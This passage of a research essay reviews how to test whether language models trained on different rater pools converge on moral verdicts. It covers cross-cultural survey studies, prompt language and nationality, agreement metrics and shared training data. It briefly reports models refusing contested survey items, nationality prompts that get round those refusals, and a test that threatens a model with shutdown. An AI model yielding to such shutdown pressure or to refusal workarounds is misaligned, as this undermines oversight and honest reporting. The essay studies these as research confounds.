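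A high correlation is also only weak evidence that two models reach the same verdicts. Suppose one respondent rates theft 1, divorce 3 and homosexuality 5, and another rates them 4, 6 and 8. Their ratings are perfectly correlated, but if 6 and above counts as "justifiable", they disagree about divorce and homosexuality. A researcher who wanted to use these 20 models would therefore have to ask them each question again with a yes-or-no wording.

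Five of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, refused at least one survey item all 20 times, so the survey comparison by country uses only 15 models, eight Chinese and seven American. The refused items included abortion, the kind of question the test most needs answered. Models that refuse may also have different moral leanings from those that answer. Every model in the study is at least a year old, and newer Chinese models may be closer to American opinion or further from it.

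### Studies that found a difference by country

An earlier study reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. According to Haslett and colleagues, Xuelin Liu and others found in 2024 that two American models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, expressed individualist values, while two Chinese models, ChatGLM-2 and Ernie, expressed collectivist ones. The only human sample was 30 Chinese university students, whom the researchers used as a stand-in for Westerners because they assumed that young, educated people are more individualist. With two models per country, any difference could easily come from the particular companies that made the models.

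*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) describes a second study that points the same way. Jivan and others (2024) compared eight models on nine cultural dimensions and found less collectivism in models trained in the United States than in models trained in China.

These findings can be consistent with those of Haslett and colleagues. Suppose that on a 1-to-5 scale of collectivism the average American scores 2 and the average Chinese person 4, while an American model scores 1.8 and a Chinese model 2.4. The models differ in the expected direction, but both are much closer to the average American. A study that compares the models only with each other would find the difference but miss that both sound American. The moral test needs the comparison with people, because a difference between two models means little until we know how far apart their populations are.

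#### Size and capability

If the developer's country makes little difference, model size may explain why models agree, as Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance*. They draw on Yuan and others (2024), who gave models dilemmas between two defensible options. The models chose truth over loyalty in 93% of cases and long-term over short-term interests in 84%. When the experimenters then added a bad consequence to the chosen action and a good one to the alternative, large models rarely switched, whether Chinese (Qwen2-72B) or American (GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B). Liu and colleagues conclude that scale, rather than country of origin, determines how firmly a model sticks to its principles.

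The evidence for this is weak. The relevant charts are reprinted from the 2024 paper, and Liu and colleagues do not test whether model size predicts the results better than country of origin, which would require small and large models from both countries. Two models can also stick firmly to their choices while disagreeing with each other.

Liu and colleagues also found that when the dilemmas became more severe over five steps, models from both countries continued to treat care consistently but diverged in their treatment of authority. Care is also the concern that made the models look American in Haslett and colleagues' data, so the populations may differ on the concern that models treat most consistently. Liu and colleagues also report that a version of Llama 3, which the American company Meta built, aligned strongly with Chinese values after extra Chinese training. This suggests that a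 model's training data matters more than where its developer is based.

A related idea is that models come to agree as they get better at reasoning. That would be more encouraging for the moral test, since good reasoners might be arriving at the truth. An amateur with no funding or institutional affiliation ran a small experiment on this. In the prompt, the model was in charge of a mining operation on another planet and had to say whether it should use an intelligent alien species as unpaid labour. It was told to reason from first principles without appealing to any existing consensus.

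The weakest model rejected the plan on moral grounds in 10 of 20 trials, and the next three did so in 11, 14 and 16. The strongest model refused to answer in every trial. In a second version, the model would be shut down unless it recommended the plan, and the figures were 10, 12, 16 and 15.

The experimenter calls the evidence preliminary and inconclusive, for good reasons. The experiment used only one scenario and too few trials (20), fine-tuning may have shaped the answers, and nobody else checked how the experimenter classified them. The gap between 10 and 16 is about two standard errors, and models next to each other in the ranking differ by only one to three trials. Three of the four models that answered also belong to the Llama family. Inventing an alien species doesn't remove the influence of training text, because condemnation of slavery is very common in that text and transfers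 easily to a new victim.

### Changing the language of the prompt

A model trained on a lot of Arabic text may have learned the moral opinions of the people who wrote it. If so, asking a question in Arabic might elicit those opinions, and one multilingual model could represent many populations.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini. They used 13 justifiability items common to the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. For each country, they put the items to the model in the languages interviewers had used there, ten times per item. Where a country had several languages, they weighted the model's answers by the share of interviews in each. For Nigeria, for example, the weights were 55% English, 28% Hausa, 14% Yoruba and 3% Igbo.

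The model's answers varied considerably between languages, but the variation did not follow differences between the populations. Grouping languages by how similar the model's answers were did not reproduce the known language families. The answers matched those of survey respondents best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Compared with the respondents' answers, the model's differed less between WEIRD and other countries, and as much or slightly more within each group.

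The effect depended on the subject. On benefit fraud, fare-dodging, tax cheating and bribery, the model gave ratings near the bottom of the scale in almost every language, and in most countries it was stricter than the population. Fine-tuning with a small $\beta$ can turn an ordinary majority into near-unanimity, so this strictness may not mean that the model holds to a moral standard that people fall short of. On political violence, the model's answers were more spread out than the populations' answers. Vicario and colleagues think this reflects how the phrase is interpreted in each case, including how severe the violence is taken to be.

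Language also identifies a population only roughly. In the data, all interviews in seven countries, from Morocco to Iraq, were in Arabic, and all interviews in twelve countries and territories were in Spanish. Because the method produces one set of model answers per language, Jordan and Egypt get identical answers, as do Mexico and Argentina. Prompting in different languages therefore cannot reproduce disagreements between countries that speak the same language.

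#### Trolley problems in 107 languages

In the widest test of prompt language, Jin and colleagues wrote 460 of the Moral Machine's dilemmas in English, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate and gave them to 19 models. To prevent refusals, they ended each prompt with an unfinished answer saying that the car should save, which the model had to complete with one of the two groups. They showed each pair of groups in both orders. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

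Each model's preferences varied noticeably across languages, with a standard deviation between 14.7 and 24.7, apparently in percentage points. Jin and colleagues sorted the languages into four groups in which one model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave similar answers. One group contained English, Finnish and Chinese, and another contained Hungarian, Kazakh and Uyghur. The model was more willing to save animals in a group that included Georgian and Filipino than in the other three, where it always favoured humans. The grouping seems unlikely to reflect the speakers' values, since it is hard to think of a moral tradition that English, Finnish and Chinese speakers share but Hungarian speakers lack.

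Some of the variation between languages probably comes from sensitivity to wording. Jin and colleagues tested five rewordings of the prompts in 14 of the languages on two Llama models. At least four of the five rewordings gave the same answer in 76% of cases. In the other 24%, rewording within a single language split the answers, so differences between languages can't all be due to culture. Machine translation adds further differences in wording.

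The models' match with human answers also had little to do with how many people speak the language. The distance between Llama 3.1 70B's preferences and human ones was 0.38 in Chinese, 0.37 in Luxembourgish and 0.58 in English, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 2.45. If more text from a population made a model a better guide to its morals, one would expect the closest match in English.

#### Newer models

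Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) provide the most recent evidence on language in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, in 13 combinations of language and country. For each answer, they measured the distance, from 0 to 1, between the model's choice and the distribution of answers in the matching population. They also measured this distance for the model's answer to the plain English question. Subtracting the first distance from the second shows how much closer the changed prompt brought the model to the population.

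Translating the question changed the answers by 0.105 to 0.137 on average, depending on the model. Only Gemini's answers moved closer to those of the language's speakers, by 0.012, while the other three models' answers moved slightly further away. So changing the language does change a model's answers, but in more or less random directions relative to the speakers' own answers.

Jeripity Venkata tested the effect of a prompt's language separately from that of a stated country. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or a career that one's parents oppose. The prompts were in English or the user's own language, with or without a sentence naming the user's country. Two other models scored the 840 replies on a five-point scale from collectivist to individualist. When the prompt named the country, switching from English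 to the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist by 0.14 points and Gemini's more individualist by the same amount. GPT-5.4's change was small and could have been due to chance. The opposite shifts in Claude and Gemini suggest that a prompt's language does not reliably lead models to express the values of its speakers.

The paper is by a single independent author, and the two scoring models agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.575). It also claims that all three models are more individualist than the people of most of the ten countries, but its survey benchmark looks unreliable. It treats item 45 of the World Values Survey as the question on divorce and item 75 as the one on gender roles. Wedgwood and colleagues list item 45 under respect for authority and item 75 under trust in institutions, and divorce is item 185. The comparison between languages doesn't use the survey,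 so this problem doesn't affect it.

### Assigning a nationality

The other way to vary the prompt is to mention a country, and Wedgwood and colleagues compared three ways to do this. The user can say where they come from, tell the model to answer as if it came from that country, or ask it how someone from there would answer. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the models to the matching population. Negative figures mean the models moved away from it.

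| Model | Translation only | User names their country | Model answers as a national | Model predicts a national's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three ways of mentioning the country did about equally well. Even the best gains were modest, since a gain of 0.075 closes about a fifth of the initial distance from the population, which was between 0.31 and 0.37. Gemini's figures also leave out many questions, because it gave a usable answer to the prediction prompt only 79% of the time and refused most often in Arabic.

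The gains were largest for questions about religion and for countries that differ from the English-speaking world in several obvious ways, such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China. Gains were small or negative for Britain, Canada and the United States. The models did badly on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 predicted far more trust among Indians than survey respondents expressed, and it missed the high level of trust in China. Wedgwood and colleagues think the models represent the more distinctive cultures in a coarse but useful way and do worse on finer differences.

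Assigned nationalities also had a small effect in Haslett and colleagues' data. On the survey items, assigning the models the participants' nationality in the prompt raised their similarity to the participants by 0.038, and matching the language raised it by 0.042. Matching the developer's country raised it by only 0.008, about a fifth as much. The models still resembled the Americans more than the Chinese.

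Models that imitate a population also make systematic errors, which matters if researchers want to use them in place of people. *GPT-4's One-Dimensional Mapping of Morality* (2024) compared GPT-4's estimates of moral opinion in many countries with survey results. The estimates were more accurate for high-income countries than for low-income ones. Real differences between countries needed two dimensions to describe them, but GPT-4's estimates varied almost entirely along one, from liberal to conservative. A model like this would have trouble representing a country whose views don't fit on that line, as might be true of one that accepts divorce but condemns euthanasia.

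Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari found another consistent error in a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. UMass Amherst (2026), where Zewail and Atari work, reports that GPT-4o portrayed less WEIRD nations as less morally concerned than they are, and was more accurate about Western ones. The team concluded that social scientists should not replace human participants with language models. That conclusion also applies to the moral test, because a simulated Nigerian pool would reflect the model's picture of Nigerians, including any errors.

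So far, models built for a particular language haven't solved this either. Wedgwood and colleagues tried Jais for Arabic, YandexGPT for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. None of them beat GPT-5.4 or Gemini at predicting its own region's answers, and Jais did worse than all four large models in Arabic. Jais and YandexGPT have only 8 billion parameters, so their poor results may be due more to their size than to their local training.

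### Imitating a population and judging for oneself

A model's verdict depends on the question $q$, on whatever else is in the prompt, $c$, and on the parameters $\theta$, which training produced partly from the judgments of a rater pool $R$. The verdict is therefore a function of the form

$$v\big(q,\ c,\ \theta(R)\big)$$

The moral test is whether $v$ stays the same when $R$ changes. Translating a prompt or naming a country changes $c$ but not $\theta$, so every answer still comes from a model that one set of raters shaped.

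Prompting one model in different languages can show little about how it would judge if it had been trained on a different population. Similarly, someone who grew up in Leeds and learned French at school will probably give the same moral opinions in English and French. That shows that their French is good, but not what they would think if they had grown up in Lyon.

Another problem with nationality prompts is that they ask for a prediction. Nine in ten of the Jordanian survey respondents said that homosexuality is never justifiable. Suppose they are mistaken, and that one model tracks moral truth while another only repeats the views of tolerant American raters. Both models should correctly predict "never justifiable" when asked how a Jordanian would answer, so their answers wouldn't show which one tracks moral truth.

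If a model gives the same verdict whatever nationality the prompt assigns, that looks more like invariance, but the model may just be ignoring the instruction or know little about the country. Haslett and colleagues cite several studies in which models barely changed their values when the prompt gave them different personas. This could be poor role-playing, and the answers alone could not show that it was moral conviction.

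Some models seem to treat a request for their own view differently from a prompt that gives them a nationality. When Haslett and colleagues asked for their own view, Claude Opus 4, Ernie 4.5 and GPT-4o each refused at least one survey item, but they answered every item when the prompt gave them a nationality. Using nationality prompts to get round refusals would therefore add answers to a question about other people.

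The scores in these studies are also a poor test of whether a model tracks moral truth, because they measure how closely its answers match the spread of opinion in a population. A model that gives the same firm answer every time scores badly. GPT-4o-mini, for example, was furthest from human preferences in Jin and colleagues' tests, partly because it always saved humans over pets, while people sometimes chose the pets. If humans really do matter more than pets, a model that tracked moral truth would also always save the humans. Wedgwood and colleagues say that moving closer to survey opinion doesn't make a model correct.

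Prompts are still useful for checking individual verdicts before any training. If a model's verdict on an act is "justifiable" in Finnish and "unjustifiable" in Hungarian, at least one answer is wrong, provided that the translations mean the same thing and the question has one right answer. Researchers can drop that question or that model at almost no cost. They would need to compare how often verdicts reverse between languages with how often they reverse when a question is reworded in one language, since a verdict that changes with every rewording is unstable regardless of language.

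Stating the user's country in the prompt is an easy way to test whether a model defers to the user. Whether parents may beat their children shouldn't depend on where the person asking was born, so a model that changes its verdict when the user says they are from Nigeria is probably adjusting to its audience.

It is also useful to ask a model to predict what most people in its country would say, in addition to asking for its own verdict. For example, a Chinese model might answer that beating children is never justifiable, although most Chinese survey respondents chose a number above 1. If it also predicts that most Chinese people would allow some exceptions, its verdict differs from public opinion even though it predicts that opinion correctly. If it predicts that they would say "never", its verdict may only reflect a mistaken picture of Chinese opinion.

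## Scoring the agreement

The obvious way to measure agreement between two models is *raw agreement*, the share of questions on which they give the same verdict. It is easy to understand but depends heavily on the mix of questions. If most of the questions concern acts that nearly everyone condemns, almost any two models will score above 90%.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, on 100 moral scenarios. All five gave the same verdict on 79 of them. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78 over the whole set but 0.08 on the 21 scenarios where the models disagreed, which is close to chance. On those 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed. Five models choosing between two verdicts at random would average about 4.7 on scenarios where they weren't unanimous.

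Madur points out that the contrast is partly artificial because the models' answers determined which scenarios counted as disputed. Agreement on the 79 undisputed scenarios was therefore perfect by definition. In the moral test, researchers should sort the questions by the raters' answers, which they have before training any model.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for luck. It asks how often two models would agree if each kept its own proportion of "wrong" verdicts but handed them out at random. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance,

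$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two models each label 80 of 100 acts wrong, and they give the same verdict on 74. By chance, both would label 64% of the acts wrong (0.8 × 0.8) and 4% not wrong (0.2 × 0.2), so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. This low figure is fair because each model labels 20 acts not wrong, but only 7 acts get that label from both, and chance alone would produce 4.

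Human judgments show the same gap between the two measures. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) had three people choose the better action in 100 everyday dilemmas. For one set of decisions, each pair of people agreed 65% to 68% of the time, which gave kappas of only 0.30 to 0.36. All three agreed almost perfectly about what would benefit the person in the dilemma, with a kappa of 0.92, so their disagreement evidently came from different views of what was right and not from inattention.

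Kappa also depends on how lopsided the verdicts are. Two models that agree on 92 of 100 acts have a kappa of 0.84 if each condemns 50 of them, but 0.16 if each condemns 95. If both condemn everything, kappa is undefined because chance agreement is 100%. Researchers should publish kappa together with raw agreement and the share of acts that each model condemns.

Even a high kappa only rules out luck, and leaves a common source as possible as tracking.

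### Correlation and cosine similarity

Some studies ask for ratings instead of verdicts, and they usually compare the ratings with a correlation or with cosine similarity. For two lists of ratings $x$ and $y$, cosine similarity is

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity can be badly misleading on raw ratings. Suppose one model rates three acts 6, 8 and 10, and another rates them 10, 8 and 6. They rank the acts in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.92 because all the ratings are positive and fairly large. If we first subtract each model's average and divide by its spread, as Haslett and colleagues did before comparing models with people, the cosine similarity becomes −1, the same as the ordinary correlation.

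Standardising this way also removes real differences in strictness, so two models' ratings can correlate perfectly even when their verdicts are opposite. A model that gives every act the same rating gets no score, because its ratings have no spread to divide by.

A correlation over many countries and topics can also be positive just because a model has picked up that people everywhere condemn theft more than divorce, even if it represents no differences between countries. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou et al., 2025) compared models' estimates of how acceptable various acts are in each country with results from the World Values Survey. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model reached a correlation of 0.44, a much larger Llama 3.3 model 0.04, and a small Qwen model −0.41. GPT-4o did much better than the earlier models, but the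 results are not comparable because the team asked it for a number directly and scored most of the others from the probabilities of contrasting statements.

### Distances between distributions of answers

A model may answer 3 on one run and 5 on the next, and a pool of raters always gives a spread of answers. Researchers can then compare whole distributions. On an ordered scale with $K$ points, a common measure is the earth mover's distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it moves:

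$$\text{EMD}(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|\sum_{j\le k} p_j - \sum_{j\le k} q_j\right|$$

Dividing by $K-1$ gives a figure between 0 and 1.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) shows why the average isn't enough. Four men and four women rated how offensive a Reddit comment was, from 1 to 5. Two men chose 2 and two chose 3. Two women chose 1, one chose 3 and one chose 5. Both groups average 2.5, although the men were mildly bothered and the women were split. The shares of men who chose a rating of at most 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the shares of women are 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75. The absolute differences add up to 1, and dividing by 4 gives a distance of 0.25.

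Williams and colleagues use total variation distance for answers that have no natural order, such as a choice of political party. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in share:

$$d_{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{r}|p(r) - q(r)|$$

It gives the Reddit comment 0.75, three times as much, because it weights a move from 1 to 2 the same as a move from 1 to 5.

Neither distance measures whether two models reach the same verdict. If one model always answers 5 on a 10-point scale and another always answers 6, their earth mover's distance is only 0.11, but they are on opposite sides of the middle. A model that always answers 1 and one that always answers 5 are four times as far apart, but both are below the middle.

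Distance measures can also favor vague predictions. Occhipinti and colleagues warn that a spread-out prediction tends to score better against a spread-out group even if it represents the group no better, so they also check whether the model's most likely answer matches the group's most common one. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' answers for all countries clustered near the middle of nearly every scale. If two pools average 2 and 8, and the models trained on them both answer 5, the models agree perfectly without taking a position.

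For the moral test, the best primary measure is therefore whether the models give the same yes-or-no verdict on each question. The other measures can help explain why the verdicts match or differ.

### What to compare a score with

An 85% agreement rate between two models could be high or low, depending on how often one model gives the same answer when asked again, how often people in the same pool agree with each other, and how often people from different pools agree.

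How often a model agrees with itself across repeated runs sets the upper limit on the agreement to expect between models. Madur asked each model every question three times with its reasoning mode off and three times with it on. Depending on the model and mode, the verdict varied between runs on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, and switching the mode changed the majority verdict on 1% to 9% of them. If a model changes its own verdict on 7 questions in 100, another model that differs from it on 7 may agree with it as often as it agrees with itself.

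The upper limit for models trained on different raters should also include the effect of retraining. Williams and colleagues split their survey respondents randomly into two halves and compared them, which gave a near-perfect score of 0.999 on their measure of which opinions go together. Shuffling the answers to remove any pattern gave about 0. The two methods they tested scored 0.09 and 0.16, much closer to the shuffled score than to the split-half score. Researchers could similarly split one rater pool at random and train a model on each half. Comparing the two models would show how much agreement is possible when moral opinion doesn't differ.

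The second comparison is with agreement among people within one pool. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), people and models judged 500 short cases from a public ethics benchmark, with three people on each case. The people agreed with each other 88.1% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa (the version for more than two judges) of 0.755. Three leading models agreed slightly more often, 91.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.815.

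The models were also more alike than people in the reasons they gave. For some cases, people and models selected the principles behind a "wrong" verdict from a list of ten, such as harm, honesty and keeping promises. To measure the overlap between two selections, Machidon and colleagues divided the number of principles in both by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 0.42 between people, 0.69 between the leading models and 0.35 between a person and a model (a figure that includes some smaller models). A common source could explain the models' close agreement, though Machidon and colleagues caution that stated reasons may not be what produced a verdict.

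The third comparison, between people from different pools, can be calculated from the pools' own answers. When asked whether homosexuality is ever justifiable, 90% of the Jordanian survey sample and 11% of the Australian sample answered "never". On this question, two randomly chosen Jordanians would agree about 82% of the time, two Australians 80%, and a Jordanian and an Australian 19%. If models trained on these pools agreed on 80% of such questions, they would be about as alike as two people from the same country. If they merely copied their raters, we would expect them to agree on 19% or less, because fine-tuning can make a majority answer nearly unanimous.

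All of these figures need margins of error. With 100 scenarios, Madur found a 95% interval for alpha of 0.70 to 0.86. Near-duplicate questions, or several questions on one topic such as abortion, make the interval too narrow because models' answers to them are not independent. Three of the 21 disputed scenarios were variants of one case with different people in it, so Madur repeated the analysis with 19 groups of scenarios.

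### How the questions are asked

Small changes in question format can move a model's answers by more than the differences between countries. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and the format changes often shifted answers by more than that.

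In a second experiment, the models judged pairs of job application letters that expressed opposite cultural values. Switching between four-, five- and six-point scales significantly changed the ratings on five of the six cultural dimensions, and asking for reasons before the rating did so on three. These models are now old, and Madur's newer ones seem steadier, since each gave the same verdict to both wordings of at least nine out of ten scenarios. But ten pairs is a small sample, and a reworded story may be an easier test than a reordered list.

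Question format is a particular danger because it can make models agree for reasons unrelated to ethics or their raters. For example, two models that tend to choose whichever option comes first will agree on some questions. Researchers can detect this by asking every question with the options in both orders and counting a verdict only if the order doesn't change it.

#### Forced choices and refusals

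A question that allows only "yes" or "no" can also produce verdicts that a model wouldn't otherwise give. Mazeika and others had found that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in each pair of 11 countries. With a four-point scale that had no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others. When they added "no preference", it chose that option in every comparison.

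Suppose two models are undecided about euthanasia but both lean slightly towards "justifiable" because of their pretraining text. A forced choice would record them as agreeing. But if the test includes a neutral option, a model trained to avoid controversy, as many are, might pick "undecided" on all the questions that matter. It seems best to ask both ways and report how much of the agreement depends on the forced choice. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares how people and models allocate scarce resources, also measures indecision. It finds that models can look aligned with people in clear cases and diverge sharply in contested ones.

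Refusals also need careful scoring. If two models both answer 80 of 100 questions and agree on 72, their agreement is 90% with refusals left out and 72% with refusals counted as disagreement. Models tend to refuse contested questions, as five of the 20 that Haslett and colleagues tested did, so leaving refusals out leaves an easier set of questions. Counting two refusals as agreement would be worse, because similar company policies would raise the score.

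### Models that underestimate human disagreement

Researchers could use models instead of raters to estimate how much populations disagree, if the models represent that disagreement accurately. Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* They gave five small models pairs of statements such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" and "In the United States abortion is never justifiable". They scored each act in each country by the difference between the log probabilities of the two statements, averaged over several wordings. They then compared how much the scores varied between countries with how much survey answers varied, using 19 acts in 55 countries from the World Values Survey and eight topics in 39 countries from a 2013 Pew Research Center survey.

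| | Average variance between countries, World Values Survey | Average variance between countries, Pew |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.075 | 0.138 |
| Models | 0.004 to 0.021 | 0.006 to 0.032 |

The scores run from −1 to 1. Converted to the original 10-point survey scale, countries' averages typically differ from the overall average by about 1.2 points, while the models' estimates differ by 0.3 to 0.65. Countries disagreed most on sex before marriage and homosexuality, with variances of 0.219 and 0.209, and least on theft and violence, both at 0.015. The models' variances did not significantly follow this pattern, and two of the models placed homosexuality among the topics on which countries agree most.

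These results are weaker than they look in the table. The largest model had 774 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the variances depend on how the team converted the probabilities to the survey's scale. The team also replaced missing survey answers with 0 on a scale that starts at 1. If a tenth of a country's respondents don't answer and the rest average 6, the country's average falls to 5.4. Because people in some countries skip more questions than people in others, this could exaggerate the differences between countries, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of more than three to one.

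The models were also describing other people's opinions, so their small variances are not a sign that they had converged on moral truth. They were wrong about how much people disagree, which is another reason to get the pools' views from the raters themselves.

### Comparing the models' agreement with the raters'

The results are most informative in a table that sorts the questions by whether the human pools agree and whether the models agree. The invented numbers below describe two models, one trained on American raters and one on Jordanian raters, answering 100 yes-or-no questions.

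| | Models agree | Models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Pools agree** | 57 questions: every explanation predicts this | 3 questions: probably noise or failed training |
| **Pools divide** | 30 questions: copying the raters can't easily explain this | 10 questions: each model may be following its own pool |

The models agree on 87 questions, but the pools also agree on 57 of these, and the models' agreement on those 57 is almost no evidence about moral truth. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), which compares moral advice from models with human judgments of real dilemmas, finds that models match people well where people largely agree but fail to capture the range of views where people are divided. Adding more questions on which the pools agree would raise the total without strengthening the evidence.

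The 40 questions that divide the pools are much more useful. Researchers can score them by replacing the chance term in kappa with the agreement expected from models that copy their raters. On the 60 questions where the pools agree, the models disagree on 3, or 5%, so one of them occasionally fails to match its raters. If the models were copying their raters and failed to match them equally often on the other 40 questions, they would agree on about 5% of those, or 2. They actually agree on 30, or 75%, so the score is (0.75 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05), or 0.74. With only 40 questions, the 95% interval for the 75% agreement runs from about 62% to 88%, still far above 5%.

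This result makes it very unlikely that each model simply repeats its own raters, but it doesn't show what the models are doing instead. When the majorities of the two rater pools disagree on a yes-or-no question, any verdict the models share must match one of them. Suppose it matches the American majority in 27 of the 30 cases. Then the simplest explanation is that both models absorbed American opinion, probably from pretraining text, and that the Jordanian feedback was too weak to change it. As with the Chinese and American models, we can't tell from the answers alone whether this happened or the models are tracking moral truth.

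In the other 3 cases, both models side with the Jordanians. For example, both might judge it wrong for adult children to leave a frail parent without help, although most of the American raters in this invented study think it acceptable. These cases deserve the closest study because the explanation for the other 27 predicts the opposite verdict.

The three shared departures from the American view could still be due to chance. Suppose each model normally gives the American view but departs from it at random on about 15% of the dividing questions, which would produce the 10 disagreements in the table. Both models would then depart from it on the same question about 2% of the time, or roughly once in 40 questions. Three or more shared departures would occur about one time in 20. A study four times the size with the same proportions would find 12 shared departures where chance predicts three or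 four, and that many would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand.

Before drawing conclusions from the 3 questions, researchers should ask them again several times, with different wordings and with the options reversed, and check that the American majority was large enough that it was unlikely to be chance. A confusing sentence could mislead both models, and their errors would then not be independent. If the results hold, the researchers should read what people have written about those questions, because the pretraining text may lean towards the Jordanian side on them even if it leans towards the American side on most others.

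## Checking whether the models share training material

If a model with American raters and a model with Jordanian raters give the same verdict, both may have learned it from the same training material. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can seldom check this directly. They can look for signs of shared data in the models' answers, or train models on data that overlaps as little as possible.

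### How models with different raters come to agree

Web text is probably the largest body of training material that models share. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which compares models' legal judgments with people's, suggests that many leading models are trained on overlapping collections derived from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adds that most leading models are trained predominantly on English text. The American and Jordanian models may therefore have been trained on the same English advice columns about disciplining children before any rater saw their replies.

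Models also learn from other models. Developers often have an existing model write example replies or grade a new model's replies, as Muthugala and colleagues did with GPT-5-Mini. A Nigerian model could pick up an American model's verdicts this way even if all its raters live in Lagos. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. One model may have learned from the other, or both may derive from the same earlier model, but the answers alone aren't enough to tell.

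Similar fine-tuning also makes models alike. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models from more than 20 developers 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", each asking for one word. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees. Since any tree is a correct answer, the truth can't explain this agreement. Word frequency in ordinary text can't explain it either. If models chose words in proportion to their frequency, the most common answer in each category would average 12% of responses, but it averaged 63%. The models' answers were also more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that allowed a comparison.

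Parikh traced part of the effect to supervised fine-tuning, the training stage in which a model learns to imitate example replies. In three pipelines whose developers had released the intermediate versions, the largest move towards the common answers came at this stage. Other work that Parikh cites suggests that it amplifies leanings already present after pretraining. Parikh also scored how unusual each model's answers were, in bits, where one extra bit means that the other models were half as likely to give them. American models averaged 1.54, Chinese models 1.59 and small open models 2.33. The similar American and Chinese averages fit the finding that models from the two countries give similar moral answers.

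Harmlessness guidelines, which tell raters to mark down dangerous or offensive replies, could affect answers to moral questions more than answers about trees. If every company tells its raters to penalise replies that condone violence against children, every model will condemn beating children, even one whose raters privately approve of it. Companies seldom publish these guidelines in full, so outsiders can only guess how much they overlap.

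#### Values inherited by reward models

A reward model is supposed to learn what raters prefer, but it is usually built from an existing language model and keeps some of that model's leanings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had used the same preference data to build one reward model on Google's Gemma and another on Meta's Llama. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama favored "Freedom".

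Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data with identical settings. The gap between the Gemma and Llama versions narrowed early in training and levelled off about a third of the way through. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 or more preference pairs, and with reward models built on Qwen, a gap remained even after 100,000. These experiments used small models and compared only two kinds of value, achievement and relationships, so they don't show how much data it would take to mitigate a gap in verdicts on euthanasia.

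A study of rater pools would normally collect far less data than this. Ali and colleagues, for example, had 27,375 ratings across five qualities. If researchers copy one base model for four pools and also build each pool's reward model from it, the base model's values enter every finished model twice, through its own probabilities and through the reward scores. A crossed design therefore has to vary the base of the reward model as well as the base of the language model, or use direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model.

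### Tracing moral reasoning to training text

Farid and colleagues tried to find out where models' moral reasoning comes from. They first asked 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, whether various actions were permissible. The models had between 2 and 70 billion parameters, and the researchers questioned them in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The researchers translated cases from two English collections and one Chinese collection, and also used cases from UniMoral, which people had judged separately in each of the six languages.

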